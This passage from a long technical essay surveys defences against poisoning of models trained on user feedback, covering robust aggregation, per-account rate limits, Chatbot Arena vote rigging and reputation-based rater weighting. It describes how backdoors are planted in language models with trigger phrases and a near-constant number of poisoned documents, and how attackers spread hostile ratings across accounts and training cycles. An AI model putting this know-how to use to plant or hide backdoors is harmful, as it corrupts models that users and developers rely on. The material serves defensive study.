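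The paper explains such failures by the distance between hostile and honest updates. Robust aggregation catches hostile updates that lie far from the honest ones but lets nearby ones through. Retraining the finished model on a small set of trusted data can erase a weakly planted backdoor, but removing a strongly planted one would damage the model. Using both should leave the attacker little or no room to plant a backdoor with updates that are close enough to pass aggregation but strong enough to survive retraining.

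Fenaux and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 trusted images, fewer than the average participant held. They counted a defence as broken if the backdoor worked at least half the time. Besides Krum and clipping, they tested the median of means, which averages updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages. They also tested FLAME, which groups updates by direction, then clips them and adds noise, and Multi-Metrics, which keeps the 30% of updates that look most typical on three measures of distance.

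| Defence | Hostile participants needed, alone | Needed with retraining | Backdoor success with retraining | Ordinary accuracy with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 68% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 27% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 14% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 36% | 79.6% |

The last three combinations also worked on handwritten digits and when participants' data differed. Fenaux and colleagues call them undefeated, which is true by their criterion, but a backdoor that works 36% of the time is still a serious problem. With eight hostile participants and no defence, ordinary accuracy was 84.6%, so these combinations lowered it by 5 to 10 percentage points. The claim that some combination closes the gap completely remains a conjecture, supported only by evidence from images.

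These results don't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues, because one hostile participant in 20 is 5%, or 500 times the share they consider realistic for an attacker who can send arbitrary updates. A developer has to decide which situation is closer to their own. For a model trained on ratings, the answer probably depends more on how easily people can get accounts than on the choice between Krum and the median.

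### Honest minorities

A rule that discards outliers also discards updates from honest users who are unusual. In the earlier keyboard example, where a tenth of users wrote in a dialect, clipping reduced those users' influence to a quarter of what it had been, and a median could reduce it to zero. If 90 users send 0 for some weight and the 10 dialect users send 1, the mean is 0.1 and the median is 0. Krum would pick an update from one of the 90. The model might never learn the dialect, no matter how much its speakers type.

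Any aggregation rule that uses only the updates and prevents a tenth of users from moving the model in some direction will also prevent a sincere tenth from doing so. Few users ever rate an answer about an obscure disease, so a median would tend to suppress both a false claim about it and a doctor's correction. The median can also give a majority more than its share of influence on questions of taste. If 60 users push a weight by −1 and 40 push it by +1, the average is a compromise of −0.2, but the median is −1, the full change the 60 wanted.

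Developers can reduce the cost in several ways:

- They can trim less. If the server drops only 1% at each end in the example with 100 users, nine of the ten dialect users remain and the result is 0.092, almost the full average. But the rule then tolerates only 1% hostile users.
- They can average within random groups before taking a median. In groups of ten, a typical group contains one dialect speaker and averages 0.1, so the median across groups is 0.1 too. The price is that one hostile user can spoil a whole group. If he can place his accounts in separate groups, 5% of users can spoil half the groups. With random placement it takes about 7%.
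- They can adapt the shared model to each user. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that this can't rescue a user if the shared model is badly corrupted, so it still needs protection.
- They can judge updates by their effects. In *FedReview*, other randomly chosen users test each update on their own data and rank it, and the server removes those that the majority ranks worst. Zheng and colleagues report up to 30% higher accuracy than with the median, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum.

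The last approach could catch a harmful update that looks ordinary, but it may not help the dialect speakers, because most reviewers will test their updates on the majority's language. A developer can protect a minority by testing the model on that group's data separately, but only if the developer already knows about the group.

Defenders of robust rules can fairly answer that an attacker who wrecks the model harms minorities too. This argument is good when attacks are common and users want much the same thing, as in spam filtering. It is weaker for a chatbot whose users want many different things and whose developer can't point to a confirmed case of poisoning.

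### When the server can't see individual updates

Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server learn only the sum of the users' updates. The server can compute an average from this sum, but it can't compute a median, which depends on the individual values, or run Krum, which needs the distances between updates. A developer who adopts secure aggregation for privacy therefore gives up the information that most of these defences use.

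The geometric median partly avoids the conflict, because each pass of Weiszfeld's algorithm needs only the sum of the weights and the sum of the weighted updates. Each phone could calculate its own weight from the distance between its update and the current estimate. But a hostile phone could report any weight, so this method protects against bad data on phones that run the software correctly, and not against Byzantine sources.

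Another compromise is to encrypt sums within small groups, so that the server sees each group's total and takes the median across groups. This tolerates fewer hostile users, as described above. Clipping is easier to combine with encryption. Sun and colleagues suggested in 2019 that users could prove the length of their updates cryptographically. Fenaux and colleagues say this can now be done efficiently with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing else about the update.

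### Medians of human judgments

The same rules can combine people's opinions directly, before any training. Suppose five people think an answer deserves scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 5.4, but the person who favours 7 can raise it to 6 by reporting 10. The median stays at 5 whether that person reports 7 or 10, and reporting less than 5 would only lower it, moving it further from 7. For a single score like this one, the median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

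Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to preference tuning in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They showed that existing methods aren't strategyproof, and that one dishonest labeller can pull the model arbitrarily far from what benefits the group. They instead estimate a separate reward function for each labeller, combine the estimates with a median, and choose a model cautiously to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. This method is approximately strategyproof if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

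Here too, removing the incentive to give dishonest feedback can make the model worse. The same paper proves that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method does k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of labellers. The proposed method also needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate what that person wants, which is realistic for paid labellers but not for chatbot users who rarely give feedback.

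Medians have a different weakness when few people vote. If only one person has scored an item, the median is that person's score. Even with many voters, one person can change the median a lot if opinion is split. With 50 scores of 0 and 50 scores of 1, a single extra voter decides whether the median is 0 or 1.

Tournesol, a platform on which volunteers compare online videos in order to recommend the best ones, has to deal with both problems, since most videos get few votes. Allouah and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, developed a voting method for such cases that limits each voter's effect on each score. One of its components is a median with a pull towards zero. Given votes x₁, x₂ and so on, it picks the score z that minimises

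z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + …

Adding one voter can change z by at most L, regardless of how that voter or the others vote. If L is 0.1, a single vote of 1 gives a video a score of 0.1, and it takes ten such votes to reach 1. With many votes, the pull towards zero hardly matters and the result behaves like an ordinary median.

This is an influence cap as defined in the first section, but applied to a score instead of a model's weights. It puts newcomers at a disadvantage, much as clipping does to dialect speakers, because a good video that only three people have seen can't score above 0.3. The bound applies to each account, so someone with ten accounts can move the score as much as ten honest voters could.

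## Limits on how often and how much one account can contribute

Clipping and robust aggregation limit what an account can do in one round, but an online learner goes through many rounds. In the earlier example with 30 users, clipping limited each user to a shift of 0.1 per round. A hostile user who pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds can move the model by 10 if nothing pulls it back. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, 100 rounds take about three weeks.

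Honest users usually pull the model back to some extent. Suppose their feedback removes 5% of the accumulated shift in every round. The shift then stops growing at 2, where the 5% it loses equals the 0.1 that the attacker adds. If he can take part only in every tenth round, the shift never exceeds about 0.25. Without corrections, the same restriction would only slow him down, and he would reach a shift of 10 after 1,000 rounds instead of 100. An attacker who picks an obscure subject will meet few corrections, so a developer shouldn't count on them.

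### Kinds of limit

The numbers in this table are only examples.

| Limit on one account | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 contributions per day | A script that sends thousands of ratings in an hour | 1,800 ratings in three months |
| 5 examples per training cycle | One account dominating a training run | About 165 examples a week on a five-hour cycle |
| A gap of 10 rounds between contributions | Pushing again before honest users can correct the model | A slow attack on a subject nobody else rates |
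| 200 contributions over the account's lifetime | Any further contributions after the 200th | Spending all 200 on one target |
| 2 examples per topic per cycle | Spending the whole allowance on one subject | The same attack in later cycles, or one spread over many topics |

Daily limits are easy to enforce. If the limit is 20 ratings, the service can refuse the 21st when it arrives. But daily limits are a poor substitute for a limit per training cycle if the company trains rarely. An account that submits 20 ratings a day for 90 days could have all 1,800 included in the same training run.

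Of these, only the lifetime budget limits an account's total contribution. But honest long-term users eventually use up their budgets and can no longer influence the model, which gives them a reason to open a second account. If the company lets the budget refill, the budget becomes another rate limit.

The company also has to remember which users have used up their budgets. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) points out that the memory needed grows at least in proportion to the number of these users. That matters for algorithms that have to run in very little memory, but one bit for each of 100 million accounts is only 12.5 megabytes. A chatbot company would probably find it harder to keep ratings linked to accounts for long enough to count them.

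A cap on each account's ratings per topic would be suited to attacks like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the hostile ratings all promote the same falsehood. It requires sorting ratings by topic, and an attacker could try to fool the sorting by varying the conversation around the falsehood. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a cap.

### A share of the data or a number of examples

A developer could cap each account's contribution at 0.1% of the training data or at five examples. The two caps are equal when there are 5,000 examples in total, but the percentage cap allows more examples per account as the service grows. Which cap protects better depends on whether more honest data dilutes an attack.

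The largest experiment on this question found that adding clean text barely diluted the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one and continued with the trigger phrase and then random tokens.

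The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to how a company would train on feedback. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

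The Llama runs used a fixed batch size of 32 and went through the data once, so the result agrees with the rough calculation in the section on attacks. The fine-tuning runs don't show what happens if a developer enlarges the batches as data accumulates.

In these experiments, the attacker wrote entire training documents rather than submitting ratings. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviours. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many thumbs-up clicks it takes to change a chatbot. But *LLM Hypnosis* reported a similar pattern for ratings, on less evidence. Its explanation, which also fits here, is that no honest user types the trigger phrase, so the clean data does little to counteract the attack.

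This makes a percentage a bad way to state a limit. A cap of 0.1% allows each account two examples out of 2,000, but 200 out of 200,000. The standard attack in *LLM Hypnosis* used 200 hostile ratings, so a single account on a popular service could supply them all. A fixed limit stays the same as the dataset grows. A percentage cap is still useful alongside it for subjects that honest users also rate, because there the attacker needs to outvote them.

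### Forty accounts or forty cycles

Suppose a developer trains on 2,000 ratings per cycle and accepts at most five from each account. An attacker who could have submitted 200 hostile ratings from one account without the cap now needs 40 accounts for one cycle, one account for 40 cycles, or a combination such as eight accounts for five cycles.

Forty cycles take just over eight days if the company trains every five hours, and ten years if it trains every three months. A company that starts training more often without lowering its limit per cycle therefore makes it much easier to carry out an attack spread over many cycles.

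Whether an attacker can get around the limit by waiting depends on what the developer carries over between cycles. If each cycle starts again from the same original model and uses only new ratings, each new model is trained on at most five of the attacker's ratings, though he may also have influenced what other users saw and rated. If each cycle starts again but uses every rating collected so far, all 200 of his ratings eventually enter the training set, so the developer has to apply the limit to the whole collection, not just the new ratings.

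If training continues from the latest model, the result depends on how fast honest feedback erodes the attack. If it erodes 5% per cycle, an attacker who submits five ratings per cycle accumulates the equivalent of about 87 ratings after 40 cycles and can never exceed 100. The revised *LLM Hypnosis* found a significant effect with 100, so even this rather optimistic assumption leaves no safety margin.

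Erosion may be slower in practice. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

They also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, forcing an attacker to spread out his contributions doesn't make each one weaker, and could even make it more effective. This is a small worry, because the researchers saw the effect only at densities they consider unrealistic. Still, the protection has to come from the lower total and from honest corrections, not from the spreading itself.

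### How Gboard spaces out its phones

Google's Gboard keyboard has used participation limits in production for years, mainly for privacy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how they work. Each training round needs updates from at least 6,500 phones. A timer on each phone makes it wait between contributions, for 24 hours in an early model and up to 144 hours in later ones. The developers track the smallest number of rounds between any phone's contributions and the largest number of times any phone took part.

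Training the next-word prediction model for Spain took 1,900 rounds. With a 144-hour timer, no phone took part more than three times, and at least 526 rounds separated any one phone's contributions. An attacker whose phone followed the rules could therefore send at most three clipped updates instead of 1,900.

An earlier version of the model, with a 24-hour timer, had a minimum gap of 313 rounds. Xu and colleagues credit the longer gap with improving the privacy bound, ρ, from 0.81 to 0.35. As with ε, a smaller ρ means stronger protection. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) lists limited participation as one of three things that determine ρ, along with the amount of noise and the number of rounds.

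The number of eligible phones limits how long the gap can be, and this alone gives users of a small language weaker protection. Spain had an estimated 4.21 million eligible phones, so at 6,500 per round the server would run out of unused phones after about 647 rounds. Portugal had only about 830,000, and its minimum gap was 54 rounds. Some phones there took part eight times in 530 rounds, and ρ was 1.86.

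The result is a weak mathematical guarantee against poisoning. For the models that rank candidate words while a person types, Xu and colleagues also report ε values from 5.13 to 9.56. Even at the lowest value, by the theorem in the section on guarantees, one hostile phone could multiply the probability of a bad outcome by about 170. The limits protect against an attacker mostly by directly reducing the number of updates the attacker can contribute.

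Even that depends on the phone following its timer. Xu and colleagues limit their guarantee to "well-behaved clients", which a Byzantine source may not be. A company that collects ratings on its own servers can enforce a limit more reliably because it can count the ratings itself.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The closest tests of per-account limits on ratings come from research on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a score ξ to each model so that the probability of model A beating model B is

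e^ξ_A / (e^ξ_A + e^ξ_B)

Leaderboard votes change each language model's score but not its weights, so these studies can't show how much harm a given number of ratings would do to a chatbot trained on them. They can help estimate how much limits on voters would cost an attacker.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attacker who recognises a favoured model by its style, votes for it whenever it appears, and otherwise abstains. They put his total cost at

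⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

where N is the number of actions he needs, m is the number each account may take, and the three costs are for an account, an action, and the software that recognises the model. (The brackets mean rounding up.) Halving m doubles the number of accounts. If accounts are free, though, it adds nothing to the bill, so a rate limit is only as good as the obstacles to getting another account.

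The simulation also shows that a limit's effect depends on whether the site counts votes or prompts. To lift the fifth-placed model to first, the attacker had to cast 3,127 votes, but he had to submit about 206,000 prompts to do so because his model rarely came up. To finish in one day, he would need 32 accounts if each were limited to 100 votes per day, or about 2,060 if each were limited to 100 prompts.

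Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way for an attacker to waste fewer prompts. All the scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also help the attacker's model, for example by hurting a rival just above it. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, an attacker who used every comparison raised his model by about ten places, while one who voted only on his own model raised it by four. Min and colleagues write that daily limits per internet address could effectively stop the simpler strategy, which may need more than 10,000 prompts to gain one place. Their own strategy can improve a ranking with a few hundred votes. With a limit of 100 votes a day, a single address could cast that many in a few days, so a limit that stops one attack may not stop a more efficient one.

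Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested how the number of votes an attacker needs changes with the size of the leaderboard. On a set of about 100,000 votes, under 2% was often enough to move a model up two or three places, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. The difference makes sense because a leaderboard attacker has to outweigh honest visitors voting on the same models.

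Fleisig and colleagues also showed that an attacker can vote honestly and still distort the ranking by choosing a topic where their model does well. Extra votes on Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. The researchers suggest grouping prompts and giving each group equal weight. But this would make each vote count for more in a group with few voters, so the site would also need to cap each account's contribution within the group.

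None of these studies tested a per-account limit against live attackers. Chatbot Arena already had rate limits and bot detection before Huang and colleagues began working with it, and its operators told the researchers that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

### What it costs to cap heavy users

Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' behaviour, for instance by setting it at their median number of queries. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, also suggests the median as the number of examples to keep per user, and adds that developers can tune this number.

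Capping each account at the median number of contributions can discard much of the data if a few people supply most of it. Suppose that in one cycle 9,000 accounts give two ratings each and 1,000 accounts give 50 each. The heavy users are a tenth of the accounts and supply 74% of the ratings.

| Ratings allowed per account | Honest ratings kept | Accounts needed for 200 hostile ratings |
|---|---|---|
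| 2 (the median) | 29% | 100 |
| 10 | 41% | 20 |
| 25 | 63% | 8 |
| 50 | 100% | 4 |
| No limit | 100% | 1 |

A cap of 50 discards no honest data here and forces the attacker to get four accounts. Lowering the cap further discards some honest data, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to get another account.

The harm a cap does to the model depends on which ratings it discards as well as how many. A heavy user's fiftieth rating may add little that the first ten didn't. But heavy users may know the product best or use it for different things, and then a cap changes both what the model learns and how much. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) describes both problems in the simpler task of counting items, where a tight cap can discard a large amount of useful data and bias the result.

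Nobody appears to have measured how much worse an online learner performs when its developer caps heavy users and changes nothing else. Gboard's live tests come closest, but they combine participation limits with clipping, noise and pretraining on public text. Compared with models trained without privacy protections, users picked the new US English model's next-word suggestions 0.39% less often, but picked those of the Brazil and India models 0.18% and 0.19% more often. The combined changes therefore made little difference, though a keyboard with millions of phones to choose from can easily do without any one of them. A cap might do more harm to a specialist tool with 500 users, 20 of whom write most of the feedback.

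A developer can reduce the loss by choosing carefully which records to drop. This is harder when a record belongs to several people, as a group chat does, because keeping it uses up part of each person's allowance. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) gives a method for keeping as many records as possible without exceeding anyone's allowance. For ordinary ratings, the developer could also keep everything and reduce the weights. If an account with 50 ratings has an allowance of two, each rating gets a weight of 1/25. The account's total weight is the same as if the developer had kept two ratings at random, but the model still learns from all 50.

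The limit can vary by user. The method in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* also works with a separate limit for each user, so a company could set higher limits for heavy users it has reason to trust.

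## Letting influence grow with an account's record

A flat limit gives an account with ten years of good feedback no more influence than one opened this morning. A developer can instead start new accounts with very little influence and raise it as their feedback proves right. Honest heavy users, who lose the most influence under a flat limit, would then regain it over time, as long as the developer has some way to check whose feedback was right.

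### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed such a method for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a person will like. Suppose the system is predicting whether Alice will like a film that Bob has rated. It takes four steps:

1. It records the prediction for Alice just before and just after it takes Bob's rating into account.
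2. When Alice rates the film herself, it calculates how much Bob's rating reduced or increased the prediction's error.
3. It adds any reduction to Bob's record and subtracts any increase.
4. When Bob rates another film, it shrinks his influence until the most harm he could do is no greater than his record plus c/n.

The developer chooses both numbers in the last step. Here n is the number of fake identities to guard against, and c is the total damage they may do.

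For example, suppose predictions run from 0 (Alice will dislike the film) to 1 (she will like it), and the error is the squared distance from her verdict. This error can never grow by more than 1, so the system can enforce step 4 by moving the prediction only a fraction of the way that Bob's rating would take it, with the fraction equal to his allowance. If n is 10 and c is 1, Bob starts with an allowance of 0.1. Suppose he recommends four films, and at full influence his rating would raise each film's prediction from 0.5 to 0.9.

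| Film | Bob's allowance | Prediction after his rating | Alice's verdict | Change in error | New allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.540 | likes it | −0.0384 | 0.1384 |
| 2 | 0.1384 | 0.555 | likes it | −0.0523 | 0.1907 |
| 3 | 0.1907 | 0.576 | dislikes it | +0.0821 | 0.1086 |
| 4 | 0.1086 | 0.543 | likes it | −0.0416 | 0.1502 |

Bob loses almost everything he gained on the first two films with one mistake. If he guessed at random, each lucky guess would raise his allowance by about 40% and each unlucky one would cut it by about 40%, so it would shrink by roughly a sixth every two ratings.

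Bob's harm to Alice's predictions can exceed his help by at most 0.1, however long he keeps rating. Ten fake Bobs can do at most 1 of net harm in total, which is the c that the developer chose. This guarantee holds however many raters are dishonest, whereas a median fails once hostile users are in the majority. An attacker gains nothing by having one account spoil a prediction and another repair it, because the second earns only what the first lost. An account also earns very little by repeating what others have said. If the prediction is already 0.95 and Alice likes the film, even a perfect rating can reduce the error by only 0.0025.

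### The price of the guarantee

Honest newcomers start with the same small allowance, so the system ignores much of what they know. If Bob were right every time in the example above, he would need 8 ratings to reach full influence. With c still at 1, he would need 22 if the developer planned for 1,000 fake identities, and 36 for 100,000. Each hundredfold increase in n adds about 14 ratings to the number he needs.

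*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) reports this logarithmic loss for the method in general. The method discards information of order at most log(n/c) from each honest rater. The paper also proves that any system with the same guarantee must discard an amount of that order in the worst case.

The proof uses attackers who guess at random. If 1,000 fake accounts guess whether Alice will like each film, about one will be right ten times in a row by luck. A system that fully trusted anyone with ten correct ratings would trust that account too. More fake accounts produce longer lucky streaks, so the system has to wait longer before it trusts anyone, and with unlimited accounts it could never use honest ratings.

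The guarantee covers only immediate damage, meaning the change in a prediction when a rating arrives. But a rating may also make the system treat two people as having similar tastes, which changes how it uses their later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this gap serious because recommenders typically use well-known algorithms, so attackers can work out the delayed effects in advance.

The gap is wider for an online learner such as a chatbot, because a developer can't easily trace a later answer to one rating. The bound of c therefore doesn't apply to such a model without a new way to measure each account's contribution.

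### Saving up good behaviour

The Influence Limiter caps net harm, so an account can badly damage one prediction after doing enough good elsewhere. Suppose Bob earns full influence with eight correct ratings, which together reduce the error by 0.94. He can then recommend a terrible film and raise its prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds 0.56 to the error. Bob's ratings have still reduced the total error by 0.38, but Alice may care far more about the bad film than about the eight predictions he improved, and Bob may have cared only about that film from the start.

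The exchange looks worse for a language model, because an attacker could earn trust by rating answers about popular films accurately, then use it to promote the insecure code described in *LLM Hypnosis*. Squared error counts mistakes on both subjects equally unless the developer gives more weight to dangerous ones. Keeping a separate record for each subject would make the attacker earn trust in programming before abusing it there, but honest users would also have to start again with every new subject.

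In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues limit when voters can earn trust. Their recommender learns which voters a user should trust from her feedback on the items she tries. Once the voters she already trusts give her enough help, it stops giving any voter more trust. This makes it harder for fake accounts to accumulate credit by endorsing things that she would have found anyway. It also withholds trust from honest voters who endorsed the same things, and Yu and colleagues argue that any design must make some trade-off of this kind.

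### Helpers and trolls at Meta

All these methods rely on Alice eventually giving her own verdict. A chatbot seldom receives anything comparable. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) instead checked users' labels against the predictions of a model trained on other data.

In their benchmark, SafetyMix, users submit messages and label them as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Each training set contained 200 messages, about ten per user. The messages were real, but the researchers simulated the trolls. Trolls made up half of the users and, in the standard version, gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

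Per-example removal divides the data into several parts. For each part, it trains a model on the others, then discards the messages whose labels differ from that model's predictions. Per-user removal uses the same predictions but discards everything from a user whose labels differ from them too often. A combined method removes the worst users, then drops individual suspicious messages from the rest. The table shows the average of the final classifier's error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would give 50%. "Gaslight" trolls are described below.

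| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

With standard trolls, the combined method recovered most of the accuracy that a perfect filter could have, and it lowered accuracy by only one percentage point when there were no trolls. Ju and colleagues conclude that considering the user as well as the message is crucial. The combined method's results support this, but per-user removal alone did worse than per-example removal. A troll who lies 80% of the time still gives some correct labels, and removing the whole user discards those too. The combined method also removed many correctly labeled messages, since only 54% of the messages it removed had false labels.

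The combined method also worked against trolls who marked everything safe (10% error), marked everything unsafe (10%), labelled at random (8%) or lied about messages chosen to be difficult (11%). It failed against gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label every one of them safe. Against these trolls, none of the methods did better than having no defence, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because of the lack of correctly labelled examples of such messages.

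The researchers also examined conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, combining each message's score with its user's average identified bad messages more accurately than scoring each message alone. This is evidence from real users that bad behaviour tends to come from repeat offenders. But users had not labelled the messages and the researchers did not retrain the chatbot, so the test doesn't show how well user scores protect a model from false feedback.

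### Learning from consistent liars

A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, if the system knows which is which. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, applied this idea to Meta's problem. He borrowed a method from essay marking, where several examiners grade each essay and a statistical model corrects for each examiner's habits.

In his simulations, five of 50 users labelled each message. The model sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how often each user says "safe" in each group. It alternates between estimating these rates from the groups and using the rates to assign messages to groups, until the rates and groups are consistent with each other. The calculation doesn't use a message's author or content.

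Suppose the model has learned that one user is right 95% of the time and four others are wrong 95% of the time. The reliable user calls a message safe and the other four call it unsafe. A majority vote would label it unsafe, but the model treats all five labels as evidence that it is safe, each multiplying the odds by 19. If 70% of all messages are safe, the odds that this one is safe are about 5.8 million to 1.

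The labels alone don't determine which group is safe, because swapping the groups and treating every helper as a troll would fit the labels equally well. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe, because any decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. With that assumption, the method inferred labels very accurately even when 90% of users were trolls, provided the trolls lied 95% of the time.

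The method did badly when 90% of users were trolls who mostly labelled at random, and was sometimes worse than a majority vote. In that setting, about 58% of messages have no honest rater among their five, so any method has little information to work with. The poor result also means that an attacker who knows about the method can defeat much of it by labelling less consistently, though random labels won't let him plant a chosen falsehood.

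The method required each user to label about 20 messages, five times as many as if only one person labelled each message. In a real service, those messages might come from other people's private conversations. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare his method directly with Meta's.

### Weighting raters in preference tuning

Studies of preference tuning also use similar models of raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method's statistical problems, describes several that give each annotator a reliability parameter, β. The higher an annotator's β, the more closely their choices follow the underlying quality of the answers.

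Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, go further with RGPO, a method that estimates which of two answers is better and how reliable each annotator is, using the same kind of alternating calculation as Ilagan. It then weights each comparison in training by how strongly the annotators agree, with reliable annotators counting for more. The researchers report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. They designed RGPO mainly to handle honest disagreement and careless work, and its formulas give limited protection against an organised attack.

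RGPO first calculates a score s, which is 1 for unanimous votes and 0 for an even split. The comparison's weight is then

½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. At s = 0 the formula gives one half. An evenly split comparison therefore keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one, so honest users who object to a false answer can reduce its weight only so far.

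A bigger problem arises when only the attacker's accounts have judged a comparison and they all agree. RGPO rescales the annotators' reliability scores within each comparison to add up to 1, so s is 1 however unreliable those accounts are. If the accounts have a history of lying, their records may help the system infer that the opposite answer is better. But accounts that have behaved well until then would get the falsehood into training at the maximum weight.

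*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip (2026)* gives each expert a trust value that can be negative. Trust rises when an expert agrees with the reward model, which predicts which behaviour people will prefer. It moves towards zero when the expert's choices look random and becomes negative when the expert consistently disagrees with the model. When trust is negative, the system reverses the expert's choices and learns from the reversed versions.

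Negative trust values can make an incompetent attacker's feedback useful, but they could also lead the system to treat honest experts as liars. The training loss multiplies an expert's trust by the difference in reward between two options. Changing the sign of every trust value and every reward difference leaves the product the same, so a model that treats the honest experts as liars fits the data equally well. Something else, such as the starting values or a few trusted examples, has to determine which version the system learns.

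### When nothing later settles the matter

These methods use agreement with other raters, or with a model trained on their ratings, as a proxy for accuracy. If 60 raters say an answer is true and 40 say it is false, the ratings look the same whether the 60 are lying or the 40 are. A record of accuracy on other questions helps only if people are equally honest on every question.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study raters who are truthful in ordinary cases and biased in critical ones. They claim that no method can find the truth from feedback alone when such raters are the majority in the critical cases. Their printed proof is flawed. Its two situations should produce identical feedback, but in one of them the biased raters' fixed answers happen to be correct, so all the raters agree. The simpler example of the 60 and the 40 still supports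 the main claim, because no rule can pick the right side in both cases.

Ghasemi and Crowley's remedy is to check the truth independently in a small random sample of cases. The system uses these audits to learn where each rater is reliable, and weights the rater's other feedback accordingly. They report that this recovered the truth when 80% of raters were hostile, while methods based on means and medians failed. In their bound, the part of the total loss that depends on audits is inversely proportional to the square root of the audit rate, so halving it takes four times as many audits.

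A chatbot company could pay experts to audit some of the answers that users rate, but random audits would rarely reach an obscure subject. If the company checks 1% of ratings and one rating in 100,000 concerns the subject an attacker targets, it will audit that subject about once per 10 million ratings. It would do better to focus audits on subjects where a few accounts supply most of the feedback, or where a new model's answers have changed.

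Some products get later evidence of whether a user's feedback was right. Cursor can see whether an accepted edit stays in the codebase, which is better evidence of the edit's quality than the click that accepted it. But this can still mislead, because insecure code that runs correctly may stay in a program for years, and every account that approved it would look reliable.

### Newcomers and minorities

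Many users never spend enough time rating to earn trust. In the previous section's example, 9,000 of 10,000 accounts gave two ratings per training cycle. At that pace, an honest newcomer who needed 22 correct ratings would take 11 cycles to reach full influence, and longer if the company could verify only some of the ratings. Records based on agreement also penalise honest minorities, such as the dialect speakers in the keyboard example or a doctor who corrects a common medical myth.

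*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) offers a guarantee that also covers minorities. In its model, pairs of users get chances to interact, and each interaction may help or hurt them. The protocol keeps a trust level for every pair and, unlike the Influence Limiter, starts by trusting everyone completely. As payoffs come in, a learning algorithm lowers the trust between some pairs and restores it between others. The same mathematics applies to users choosing films or restaurants, if the system treats each item as a participant whose payoff doesn't depend on whom it meets.

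The benchmark is what a group of honest users would have gained by always interacting with one another and with nobody else. With N users and T chances to interact, the protocol guarantees that the group's expected total payoff falls short of this by at most order

ρ∛(NT²)

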